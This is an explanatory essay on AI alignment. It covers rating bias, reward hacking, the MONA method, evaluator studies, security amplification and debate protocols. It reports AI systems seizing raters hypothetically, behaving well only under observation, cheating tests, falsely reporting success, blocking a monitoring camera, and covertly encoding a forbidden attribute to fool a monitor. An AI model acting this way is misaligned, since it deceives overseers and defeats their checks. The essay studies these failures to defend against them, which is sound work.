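Wentworth thought the word "bias" misleading, because it suggests ratings that are a little off. In many situations, he said, ratings are spectacularly far from what people want. He agreed that ratings that were only a little off everywhere would be fine, and a short calculation supports him. Suppose the rating $r(x)$ of an output never differs from its true value $v(x)$ by more than $\varepsilon$. Let $\hat x$ be the output with the highest rating and $x^*$ the output with the highest true value. Then

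$$v(\hat x) \;\ge\; r(\hat x)-\varepsilon \;\ge\; r(x^*)-\varepsilon \;\ge\; v(x^*)-2\varepsilon$$

The system loses at most $2\varepsilon$, however hard it searches. This guarantee no longer holds if raters greatly overrate even one output that the search can reach.

Tyre thought an experience of his own was a counterexample to the inequality, but it fits. At 20 he set himself a daily target of pages to read, and he drifted toward light books. It seemed to him that an ordinary rough measure had gone wrong without being wildly off anywhere. But a page count greatly overrates light books, the kind he ended up reading.

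Wentworth expected an AI trained on ratings to end up pursuing its own idea of the rating process, even if it also had a good idea of what people want. Whenever the rating and what people want differ during training, pursuing the rating gets more reward. For example, queues might take up 95% of a visitor's time at a theme park but only 30% of her memory of it, so her rating afterwards wouldn't reflect the day she had. A more powerful system with the same aim could lock the raters into suits that press the thumbs-up button for them, or fill the ratings database with thumbs-up.

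Tyre objected that training would punish a system for seizing its raters. Wentworth replied that a system with a good model of its training would behave well in a simulated test, because the real raters watching would mark it down if it didn't. Outside the simulation, the same reasoning would lead it to seize the raters, since nobody would be left to mark it down. The system could do this without planning to deceive anyone.

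Tyre then suggested that a system might learn a plain aversion to hurting people early on, before it understood its raters, and keep it. He saw that the aversion would have to generalize from stabbing and shooting to any violation of a person's body, but not as far as the dangerous idea of "whatever the raters would punish". Wentworth expected fixed habits to matter less in more general systems. Tyre thought GPT-4 looked more like a collection of habits than a planner, and he ended up half persuaded. The o3 checkpoints give Wentworth some support, since they sided with the grader more as capability training went on, but that run included no safety training that might have instilled an aversion like the one Tyre described.

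Wentworth also noted that item 20 describes what happens if an AI optimizes hard for ratings, and leaves open whether training produces such an AI. Christiano accepts that consequence. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, he writes that there is probably no reward function developers could physically build that he would want an arbitrarily smart AI to optimize as hard as possible, but that training an AI to maximize a reward doesn't generally give it the motive to maximize that reward.

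Another reply is that neural networks can learn well despite bad labels. A network can learn to recognise handwritten digits even when its data contains twenty random labels for every correct one. On this view, biased ratings should make networks slightly worse, not deadly.

Suppose a picture of a 7 has 21 labels, one correct and twenty chosen at random from the ten digits. On average, two of the random labels are also 7, so 7 appears three times and every other digit appears twice. About 86% of the labels are wrong, but 7 is still the most common, so a network that learns the most common label gets the picture right.

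The reply also works for systematic mistakes that only a minority of raters make. It fails for mistakes that most raters make, which are the kind item 20 concerns. If most raters read a 7 with a crossbar as a 4, for example, the most common label is wrong.

Even a mistake that an AI shares with its human evaluators may do only limited harm until an optimization process searches for it. Best-of-100 selection, for example, raised the rate of fabricated clauses from 1% to 63%. Whether a mistake is lethal depends on which outputs or actions the search can choose from, and a chatbot that can only write text about leases has far fewer dangerous options than a system that can build things or control machines.

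The human-parity defence also fails to excuse item 20. The raters' biases are human, but no rater would lock her colleagues into suits. She wouldn't be fooled by it either, because the system in that scenario no longer needs her to believe anything.

### People also work to please their judges

A defender can object that the humans in the baseline also optimize for approval. Lawyers want clients to like their advice, researchers want reviewers to accept their papers, and both learn what works. It therefore seems unfair to blame an AI for errors that come from seeking approval.

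A trusted person's record already includes some approval-seeking, so the human-parity defence can excuse that amount in an AI, but no more. Suppose one draft in 1,000 contains an error that the client would prefer to the truth. A lawyer who writes three drafts and sends the one the client will like best sends the error about 0.3% of the time. A system that does this with 100 drafts sends it about 9.5% of the time, so parity with the lawyer excuses only about a thirtieth of the system's rate. The lawyer may also recognise the error and discard the draft, but a reward model trained on clients' reactions is not trained to reject errors that clients like.

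People in some occupations optimize for approval much harder than this lawyer does. An AI that writes advertisements could mislead people as often as a good copywriter does and still pass the replacement test. Here the weak point is step 1, because few people would name an advertiser as the person they trust to tell them about a product.

### One mistake in many copies

Suppose 1,000 lawyers each advise one client about the same standard lease, and each has a 2% chance of misreading it. About 20 clients get bad advice. Now suppose one model advises all 1,000 clients, with a 2% chance of misreading the lease every time. The average is still 20, but most likely either nobody gets bad advice or everybody does.

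A second opinion from the same model also loses its value. Two copies of the model both misread the lease 2% of the time, fifty times as often as two independent lawyers (0.04%). Real models vary somewhat from one answer to the next, so their rate would lie between 0.04% and 2%.

The defender can reply that 1,000 copies of one lawyer would share her blind spots, so the model still does what she would do. That is true, but nobody had a reason to trust 1,000 copies of one lawyer, because clients trust a profession whose members notice one another's mistakes. A fair test therefore compares the model with the arrangement it replaces, and the model can match each lawyer in that arrangement and still do worse than all of them together.

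Some of Christiano's proposals combine many copies of a person, each working for a short time, into a more capable system. In *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*, Yudkowsky objected that the good intentions of the parts need not carry over to the whole. If good people each carry out one small step of a huge computation that none of them understands, their goodness has no influence on what the computation does. He also expected a much smarter system trained to win the approval of such people to hack them, because people are not secure systems.

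Christiano agreed that well-meaning parts can carry out a harmful search. But he argued that misalignment comes from particular optimization pressures, and that one can start with weak agents free of those pressures and combine the agents without adding any. The disagreement is about whether people can split difficult intellectual work into pieces without such a search, which Christiano hoped to settle by experiment. Until someone settles it, a defender can't assume that a large system of imitators behaves as the person they imitate would.

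### People in situations nobody has faced

A faithful copy of a good lawyer might still fail if it had authority over every lease in a city and ran a thousand times faster than she can think. It would receive requests no lawyer has received, from people with strong reasons to find an argument that works on it, and it would have no colleagues working at its speed. The lawyer might fail in that position too, and if she would, the copy has inherited its failure from her and step 2 holds.

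Step 1 is then the doubtful step. People trust her because of how she behaves in ordinary conditions, and human judgment may be reliable only in conditions fairly close to those. A network that does well on familiar pictures can fail badly on strange ones, and there is no obvious reason why people's values couldn't fail in the same way.

The worry is smaller because people can often tell that a situation is strange, and they can slow down, consult others and check their reasoning against their gut feelings. Christiano also argued in *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal* that even people with only a short time to think will eventually converge on good enough answers to the questions we face. Yudkowsky, however, thought it a huge demand for a copy to remain a good person under "odd strains", such as being one piece of an enormous bureaucracy.

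Another idea is to have the AI follow what people would conclude in a safe and familiar setting, with time to reflect and new experiences only when they feel ready for them. This protects their judgment from pressure and manipulation. However, people in such a setting may misjudge circumstances they haven't experienced. The AI would also have to predict their conclusions accurately without data, because nobody can observe these hypothetical people.

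These replies make a failure less likely, but none of them gives people who trust a lawyer with their leases a reason to trust her with a city. For that, they would need evidence of how she or people like her behave as they gain power.

An AI can also create the strange situation itself. An assistant that searches widely for whatever will most appeal to its user may find entertainment she can't put down or an argument she can't resist. She would fail when she met it, but she met it because of the search, so this is a created failure, like the fake diamond in the vault.

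### Safety research judged against the human baseline

The comparison with people matters most in alignment research, because developers hope to have AI agents do much of it. Bowkis and colleagues consider a plan in which each generation of agents studies the next. The research ends in an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next generation isn't scheming, meaning covertly pursuing a hidden goal. They assume the agents are honest and don't sabotage the work, and ask what could still go wrong.

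They readily accept that human research contains errors too. Judging how much an experiment on a weak model says about a stronger one is what they call a hard-to-supervise fuzzy task, one with no clear criteria for success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. People and agents trained on human data would both make undetected mistakes at it. Bowkis and colleagues nevertheless give five reasons why errors in AI-written research would be harder to find than those in human research. Two are already familiar: the greater pressure to win reviewers' approval, and alien mistakes. The other three are:

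- Agents share weights, training data and training processes, so their errors are more correlated.
- Agents can produce far more research, which gives an assessment a larger body of evidence with more hidden connections in it.
- Safety methods for very advanced AI may rest on arguments that people can't follow.

Correlation and volume can cause trouble even if every paper is sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that the next agent isn't scheming but all rely on the same theory of how agents behave. As an invented example, suppose an assessor starts at even odds, and each paper's result is twice as likely if the agent isn't scheming as if it is. The probability of scheming falls to about 0.1% if the papers are independent, but only to 33% if the shared theory means that they amount to a single piece of evidence.

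The same problem can arise when agents design the measures of success. People currently design most of these measures, and agents try to improve the scores. Bowkis and colleagues expect measures designed by agents to contain more flaws that are hard to spot, and every later project that optimizes a flawed measure will inherit the flaw.

The paper reports no experiment comparing AI research with human research, and says only that AI research that has passed human review could contain more errors than equivalent human work. It does cite developers' evaluations of models on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. These figures show that models produce misleading work under pressure, but the paper gives no figure for human programmers on the same tasks, and it considers many such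 errors fairly easy to catch at present.

Christiano is more hopeful about checking. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, he says that checking an idea is much easier than coming up with it in almost every area of research and development, and he thinks people could probably verify an AI's contributions to alignment research. Bowkis and colleagues would agree about "crisp" tasks, such as a mathematical proof or the code for an experiment, but they disagree about the judgments that connect those results to a conclusion about safety.

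Even if the agents matched human researchers, the plan might be unsafe. Physicists believed for decades in the luminiferous aether, a substance that was supposed to carry light, until experiments and a better theory corrected them. Most fields can recover from mistakes like this because later work exposes them. But if a safety assessment is too optimistic, the developer may release a misaligned AI before anyone finds the error. A human team that made the same mistake would cause the same disaster, so matching the team shows at most that the agents added no risk of their own.

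### Verdicts on each kind of failure

**Inherited failures.** The defence can excuse these, because a person really would do the same. It needs several conditions:

- The developer claims only that the AI matches a person.
- In the replacement test, the person fails about as often as the AI on the questions it will actually face, including any that its own optimization brings about.
- The AI's mistakes coincide no more than those of the people it replaces.
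- People have reason to trust that person with this task, in these conditions and at these stakes.

If the lease assistant confuses two dates 2% of the time, as lawyers do, and a second lawyer checks its work as before, the defence's conditions can all be met. That doesn't help the client who misses her deadline, since the defence shows only that she would have run the same risk with a lawyer. A firm that finds a 2% error rate too high should refuse the assistant for the same reason it would refuse the lawyer.

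When training amplifies a failure that people also show, the human-parity defence covers only the human share. If people stop at page 12 in 20% of cases and the optimized assistant does so in 70%, the other 50 percentage points count against the training. A defender therefore needs a measured human rate, which the sycophancy studies, for example, don't provide.

The defence cannot excuse created failures, because people rarely or never do what the AI did. Saying that people would be fooled by such a failure only repeats part of its definition. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, human judges accepted more wrong answers after the AI was trained. The judges were human before the training too, so their being human does not excuse the increase. A person trained on the same approval might do the same as the AI, like the student who learned to misquote for her examiner, but that is a reason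 to change the marking, since it spoils people and AIs alike.

A person wouldn't make the errors that come from an AI's learning process either, so the human-parity defence doesn't excuse them. A developer can argue instead that the errors are easy to notice or that more data will remove them, and tests can settle both claims.

When people and a network make the same error, as on the altered animal photographs, whether the error is excusable also depends on who searched for the input. If an outside attacker found it, the network's error is as excusable as a person's, though the developer still has to protect the system from attack. If the AI's own planner found it, the system created the failure, even if its classifier labels the input exactly as a person would.

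## What limiting optimization or strengthening the evaluator changes

The lease assistant's invented clauses depend on both a search for high-scoring answers and an evaluator who scores invented clauses highly, so a developer can work on either. Two methods from earlier sections restrain the search. A quantilizer caps how much more common any output can become than it was under the base policy, and the sycophancy correction brings wrong agreement back to its starting rate. Neither helps with an error that the base policy already makes often and the evaluator doesn't notice.

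### Rewarding one step at a time

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, introduces "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", which limits how far ahead an AI is trained to optimize. The method is designed for multi-step reward hacks, a kind of failure created by optimization. These hacks need at least two actions, neither of which is enough alone, whereas in a single-step hack one bad action earns a high reward. Suppose the lease assistant drafts the checklist that evaluators will use to mark its answer, and then writes the answer. A checklist that omits the schedules looks harmless, but it lets an answer based on page 12 get full marks.

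Ordinary reinforcement learning can teach this trick because credit for the final mark flows back to the checklist. At step $i$ of a task with $T$ steps, it favours actions that raise the total reward still to come:

$$r_i + r_{i+1} + \dots + r_T$$

MONA replaces that total with

$$r^I_i + r^A_i$$

where $r^I_i$ is the immediate reward for the step and $r^A_i$ is an overseer's estimate of how much the step will help later. She makes the estimate without seeing what the step leads to. The assistant then gains nothing from the marks that a lenient checklist brings, unless the overseer thinks a lenient checklist is a good idea.

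Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, giving both methods the same rewards.

A Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model scored the tests for correctness, but not for how well they covered the problem. After about 500 steps of ordinary training, the model often wrote the same trivial test ten times. For a list-sorting problem, it used a list that was already in order, and its code returned the list unchanged. The model trained with MONA earned less reward but did better on held-out tests.

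A model had to summarize a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject the loan from the summary alone. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the rewarded decision, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. Each match earned 1 point and each mismatch −1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.4, and MONA reached about that level.

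The model given ordinary training scored higher by covertly encoding the applicant's nationality in the tone of its summary. It described a Welsh applicant's debt burden as very low, but when the researchers changed the applicant's nationality to English, it wrote that the slim margin "needs careful consideration".

The monitor may not have caused the hiding. In one experiment the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality, and the ordinary model still hid it. They think the model already tended not to mention nationality before training.

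On a small grid, an agent earns a point for pushing a box into a hole, and a camera ends the game when it sees this happen. An agent that blocks the camera with one box can score twice. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reports from the original project's data that ordinary training led to this hack 91.5% of the time. With MONA, the agent never hacked, and it did the task as intended 99.9% of the time.

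The approval in that comparison was ideal because the researchers calculated it from a policy that already did the task properly. Heath replaced it with classifiers trained to predict good and bad behaviour. The best run with these classifiers also showed no hacking, but the agent did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained it for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work. An agent that mostly fails at the task gives little evidence about whether a fully trained one would hack.

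How the overseer forms her estimate matters more than how precise it is. In the grid, Farquhar and colleagues added a lot of noise to the approval and could still find a planning horizon that gave good results without hacking. In the loan task, they let a frozen copy of a model decide from each summary and used the result as approval. The model in training went back to hiding nationality in the summary's tone, and the frozen copy picked it up. Approval therefore has to depend on whether a step looks sensible to the overseer, not on how it turns out. The researchers warn that even a prediction market could fail in this way, since traders who spotted the hidden nationality would correctly forecast a high reward.

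MONA removes the training incentive for created failures that take several steps, but not for those that take one, such as inventing a clause or flattering the evaluator. Farquhar and colleagues also prove that a MONA agent still has an incentive to influence the approval of its current step. If the overseer misjudges which steps are useful, the agent learns her mistake.

The same limit applies to the vault. Suppose the planner needs a guard's approval for each action. She would refuse to let it bring a replica diamond into the building because that would look suspicious. But if the planner presents the whole operation as one action and shows her only the predicted footage, MONA changes nothing, because each step has to be small enough for her to judge.

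An agent trained with MONA can't learn good strategies its overseer doesn't understand. When DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, its 37th move in the second game looked like a blunder to top players, so an overseer would probably have marked it down. MONA can still do better than imitation. If approval reflects how much reward an expert would expect to earn from that point on, then in theory a perfectly trained MONA agent earns at least as much reward as the expert. This guarantee is useful only to the extent that the reward measures what developers want. In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues thought that the systems of the time probably didn't need MONA, and advised developers to try closer monitoring first.

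### Agents that look for a high grade

MONA changes what training rewards, but a trained agent might still choose plans by estimating how a grader would score them. Alex Turner (TurnTrout) argued in *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs* (2022) that developers shouldn't build such agents.

In one thought experiment, a mother whose son is in trouble at school could make him care about working hard, or about doing whatever she would rate as working hard. Both versions of the son behave alike at first. As the son who cares about ratings gets smarter, he notices that his mother has a crush on the gym teacher and unwittingly gives higher ratings to plans that involve being near the teacher. Later he looks for an argument so persuasive that she would give any plan top marks, which the son who cares about working hard has no reason to do.

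An agent that considers every possible plan and picks the one with the highest grade is like best-of-N with an enormous N, so it finds whichever plan the grader overrates most. Turner doubted that a smarter grader would help, because the agent would also get smarter and would aim at the grader's weak points. He was not satisfied with quantilizing either, because nobody knows which base distribution of plans to use. He had no objection to using a grader during training, as long as the trained agent did not end up with high grades as its goal.

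Commenters raised several objections, and Turner answered most of them:

- **Planning is useful, so people will build planners.** Turner agreed that agents need to plan. He objected to a plan's grade being the agent's goal.
- **An AI that doesn't search for the best plan will lose to one that does.** Turner thought the opposite. An agent that searches everywhere has to spend effort defending its own judgment against whatever the search turns up, and a sensible agent would avoid those regions.
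- **People don't search everywhere, yet they still fall for scams and cults.** Turner replied that other people had usually designed the trap. The commenter answered that many strange ideologies come from people sincerely trying to answer hard questions. An AI as capable as a whole society might need to do as much searching as that society does, and could run into as many dangerous ideas.
- **Charitable funders face proposals written to impress them, and nobody calls their work hopeless.** Turner accepted that funders should make their checks harder to fool, but said that nobody designing a charity from scratch would fill it with people who cared only about winning grants.

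Another commenter asked how the mother is supposed to make her son care about the work itself. This is the hardest question for Turner's approach. Turner pointed to a separate proposal for training an agent to value diamonds, but he didn't claim to have made search safe. He wrote that "if you give value-child bad values, he will kill you".

If developers could instil the right values, they would remove the created failures that come from an agent's own search for approval. But they would have to do this through training, which could pass on human mistakes if it used human judgments. The late o3 checkpoint behaved more like the rating-seeking boy, but its training made no attempt to instil honesty.

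### Giving the evaluator more time and help

The obvious way to strengthen evaluators is to let them check more. In *Confirmation Bias* (AAAI 2026), Recchia, Mangat and colleagues tested simple versions of this on people who knew that an AI was usually but not always right.

In the first experiment, which Recchia and colleagues describe in full in a 2025 preprint, 192 people each answered four questions on law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. People first guessed alone and got 55% right, then questioned GPT-3.5, whose answers were right for three of the four questions. Afterwards they got 71% right, less than the 75% they would have scored by copying the AI. They moved towards the AI's answer even when it was wrong, though by about half as much as when it was right.

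Half of these people also read arguments the AI had written for both answers. This made no clear difference overall. It did make them more accurate on the questions the AI got wrong, but the researchers hadn't planned that comparison in advance.

In the second experiment, 106 paid freelancers answered 48 questions each, with about 20 minutes to research each one online. For each question they saw an answer from GPT-4, which was again right 75% of the time. Some also received a list of points to research that GPT-4 had written. Participants got 73% right with the list and 74% without it. In both groups, research made people more confident in the AI's answer even when that answer was wrong. The same happened among later participants, who earned $15 for every correct answer. Recchia and colleagues suspect that people trusted the whole answer more whenever they found support for any part of it.

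Ten other people researched the questions without seeing any AI answer, and they also got 73% right. Two of them beat all 106 freelancers in the main experiment, and two did worse than almost all the freelancers. Ten people are too few to show that hiding the AI's answer helps.

These results seem to conflict with a 2022 experiment led by Samuel Bowman, in which people who could consult a model did better than either people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed its data and found that, on factual questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to answer correctly. This suggests that many participants answered from their own knowledge when they could and otherwise accepted the model's answer. Suppose a woman knows the answers to 20 of 100 questions, and the model is right on 75% of the questions, whether or not she knows the answers. She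 gets 20 right herself and 60 of the other 80 by copying the model, so together they score 80% without her catching any mistakes by questioning it. Once a model can correctly answer every question she can, she does just as well by copying all its answers.

This explanation is plausible but incomplete. People may have sent more messages because a question was hard, which would also produce the pattern. The reanalysis did not find this pattern on the reading questions in the same data, where people also did better with the model's help.

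Nobody had trained the AI to win these participants' approval, so the experiments show that evaluators approve wrong answers even when the AI isn't optimized against the evaluators. The experiments don't measure how many more wrong answers evaluators would approve if the AI were optimized that way. Recchia and colleagues also say that we can learn little about more elaborate methods from results with such simple ones.

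### Splitting the input so that nobody sees all of it

Christiano's security amplification is more elaborate and starts from his measure of security, which is how hard it is to find a bad input. He later made this more precise by asking how many random questions it would take, on average, to find one. He felt fairly safe assuming that 100 million questions would contain no attack on a careful person, and fairly unsafe assuming the same of $10^{30}$. Ten people each writing a question every 30 seconds would produce about two million a year, so researchers could begin to test the lower figure.

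The method spreads the reading of one input over many copies of a person, or of an AI that imitates her. Each copy handles one small piece and passes on an abstract message about it. Take "not playing solitaire", his imagined phrase that robs its readers of their judgment. The copies process it as follows:

1. One copy receives a message that there is a sentence containing a list of words, but doesn't see the words.
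2. Other copies each look at a single word and answer questions about it.
3. Further copies combine the answers into a description of the meaning, such as "something is not doing a certain activity". The activity itself stays behind a pointer that other copies can look up.

The group can respond to the sentence without any copy reading the phrase, so an attacker can't succeed just by writing the phrase down and has to steer the copies into producing it themselves. The copies can make this harder by choosing their wording partly at random. The method works only if the weakness is rare from the start, because the copies would soon produce a common phrase like "one more" by accident.

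Christiano hoped a developer could train an AI to imitate a person, combine many copies into a group that is harder to attack, train a new AI to imitate the group, and then repeat the process with copies of the new AI. If each round doubled the work an attacker had to do, twenty rounds would multiply it by about a million.

Persuasive but bad arguments are harder to handle than magic phrases, because somebody eventually has to judge the argument. Christiano suggested having the copies check one step at a time, asking whether a conclusion follows from two premises, and having another copy check the record of those verdicts. An attacker might still find an argument that produces a misleading record, a misleading record of checking that record, and so on. Christiano couldn't think of a convincing example, but he said that such an example would block the method.

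Splitting a task among copies also reduces their ability. A bilingual person can translate a sentence without being able to explain how. If no copy may see the whole sentence, the group translates worse, and after enough rounds of splitting it may end up looking words up in a dictionary. Christiano accepted this loss and hoped that many limited copies together could still reason about anything.

In a later note on his original proposal, Christiano wrote that the basic approach still seemed plausible but that this way of splitting work "on its own can't work". He didn't explain why in the note.

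If some version of the method worked, it would mainly remove inherited weaknesses that an attacker has to search for. It would only work on rare weaknesses, so people's frequent mistakes, such as confusing two dates, would remain. It could also prevent failures created by optimization, since Christiano wanted to use the more secure system to score the results of a large search. It would not remove errors that come from the learning process.

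### Adversaries smarter than the defender

The researcher Wei Dai pressed Christiano on whether an AI could ever be secure against attackers cleverer than the people defending it. Dai hoped that controlling AI wouldn't require such security. Christiano wanted to handle only attackers no smarter than the best AI that people could build with the available computing power, because a powerful enough attacker could always break in physically. He said the trouble with ordinary security flaws is that the attacker doesn't need to be much smarter than the defender.

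Dai knew of only two ways to secure a computer system. Defenders can prove that it is secure, but that requires an exact definition of "no smarter than the best AI", which nobody has. Or they can find the flaws before the attacker does, but this fails against an attacker even slightly smarter than they are.

Christiano thought the only realistic option was adversarial training, with a "red team" searching for inputs that make the system fail. Dai objected that a red team's abilities limit the kinds of flaw it can find, and that a person still has to recognize each failure. An attacker could look for failures that the person can't recognize.

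That objection is about created failures. A judge who approves an invented clause from the lease assistant would also approve it when a red team showed it to her, so the clause would stay in the system. Christiano's answer was to amplify the judge's security. He said he had no solution yet, and that his method didn't use the assumption that the attacker's intelligence was limited.

### Letting a debater overrule some of the judge's answers

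In the UK AISI post that distinguished natural questions from induced ones, Geoffrey Irving assumes that people make some mistakes and proposes trying to keep those mistakes from deciding a debate, rather than trying to stop people from making them.

Of the two AI debaters, Alice tries to show that a claim is true and Bob tries to show that it is false, and people answer the few questions that decide the matter. Irving assumes that people are wrong on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of questions drawn from some distribution $\mu$, and that nobody knows which ones. He then adds a rule:

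- Bob chooses a test that marks certain questions as unreliable.
- Whenever the debate asks people a marked question, Bob may replace their answer with any answer he likes.
- His test may mark at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the questions in $\mu$.

If the assumption holds, the set of questions that people get wrong is small enough for Bob to mark all of it, so he can correct every mistake that would have helped a false claim. With unlimited computing power on both sides, Alice wins exactly when she has an argument that survives errors on any fraction $\varepsilon$ of the questions. Suppose there are 10,000 equally likely questions and $\varepsilon$ is 1%. Bob may overrule the answers to 100 of them, so Alice needs enough separate lines of support that at least one survives any 100 wrong answers.

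Bob's test covers too many questions for him to write it out. Irving suggests freezing a copy of Bob, called Cliff, before the debate begins. Whenever a question comes up, the judge asks Cliff whether to reject it, then resets him so that he can't adapt. Sampling questions from $\mu$ shows whether Cliff rejects too many. However, Cliff must work out in advance which answers to reject, which could be very hard. Real debaters also have limited computing power, so they could handle only sets of errors with a short enough description.

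The guarantee depends on which distribution of questions $\mu$ is. Suppose people are wrong on 1% of natural questions, but trained debaters have learned to steer 90% of their disputes to those questions. If $\mu$ is the natural distribution, Bob's allowance covers all the human mistakes, but it also lets him overrule most of the answers in a typical debate, so Alice may be unable to prove true claims. If $\mu$ is the distribution the debaters induce, Bob may overrule only 1% of the answers used in the debate. People get about 90% of those answers wrong, so the assumption fails and most of the mistakes stand.

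Irving notes that for either distribution, the claim that people err on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ remains an assumption.

Wei Dai asked how anyone could check it. For many of the most important questions, no correct answer is available to compare with people's answers. Irving offered two options. Developers can sometimes get better answers by spending more, for example on a team of experts with plenty of time, and count how often ordinary judges disagree with those answers. This requires knowing $\mu$, which he called hard. Otherwise, they can raise $\varepsilon$ until the debates stop making useful progress, then lower it a little. He admitted that this option "isn't amazing". It doesn't measure people's real error rate, which could be higher than $\varepsilon$.

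Dai also worried that the rule might be too strict to be useful. In his example, Alice and Bob debate whether a particular computer program ever stops, and the judge always answers such questions correctly. Questions about that one program are a tiny fraction of questions about all programs, so Bob can overrule every relevant answer. Alice then loses even when she is right, unless she can prove her claim without the judge. Irving's reply covered only how to choose $\varepsilon$.

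If people's error rate does stay below $\varepsilon$, the protocol stops systematic human mistakes from winning debates, whether a debater searched for them or they came up by chance. It doesn't make the debaters honest. It also doesn't correct people's mistakes, so any AI that learns directly from their answers would still inherit them.
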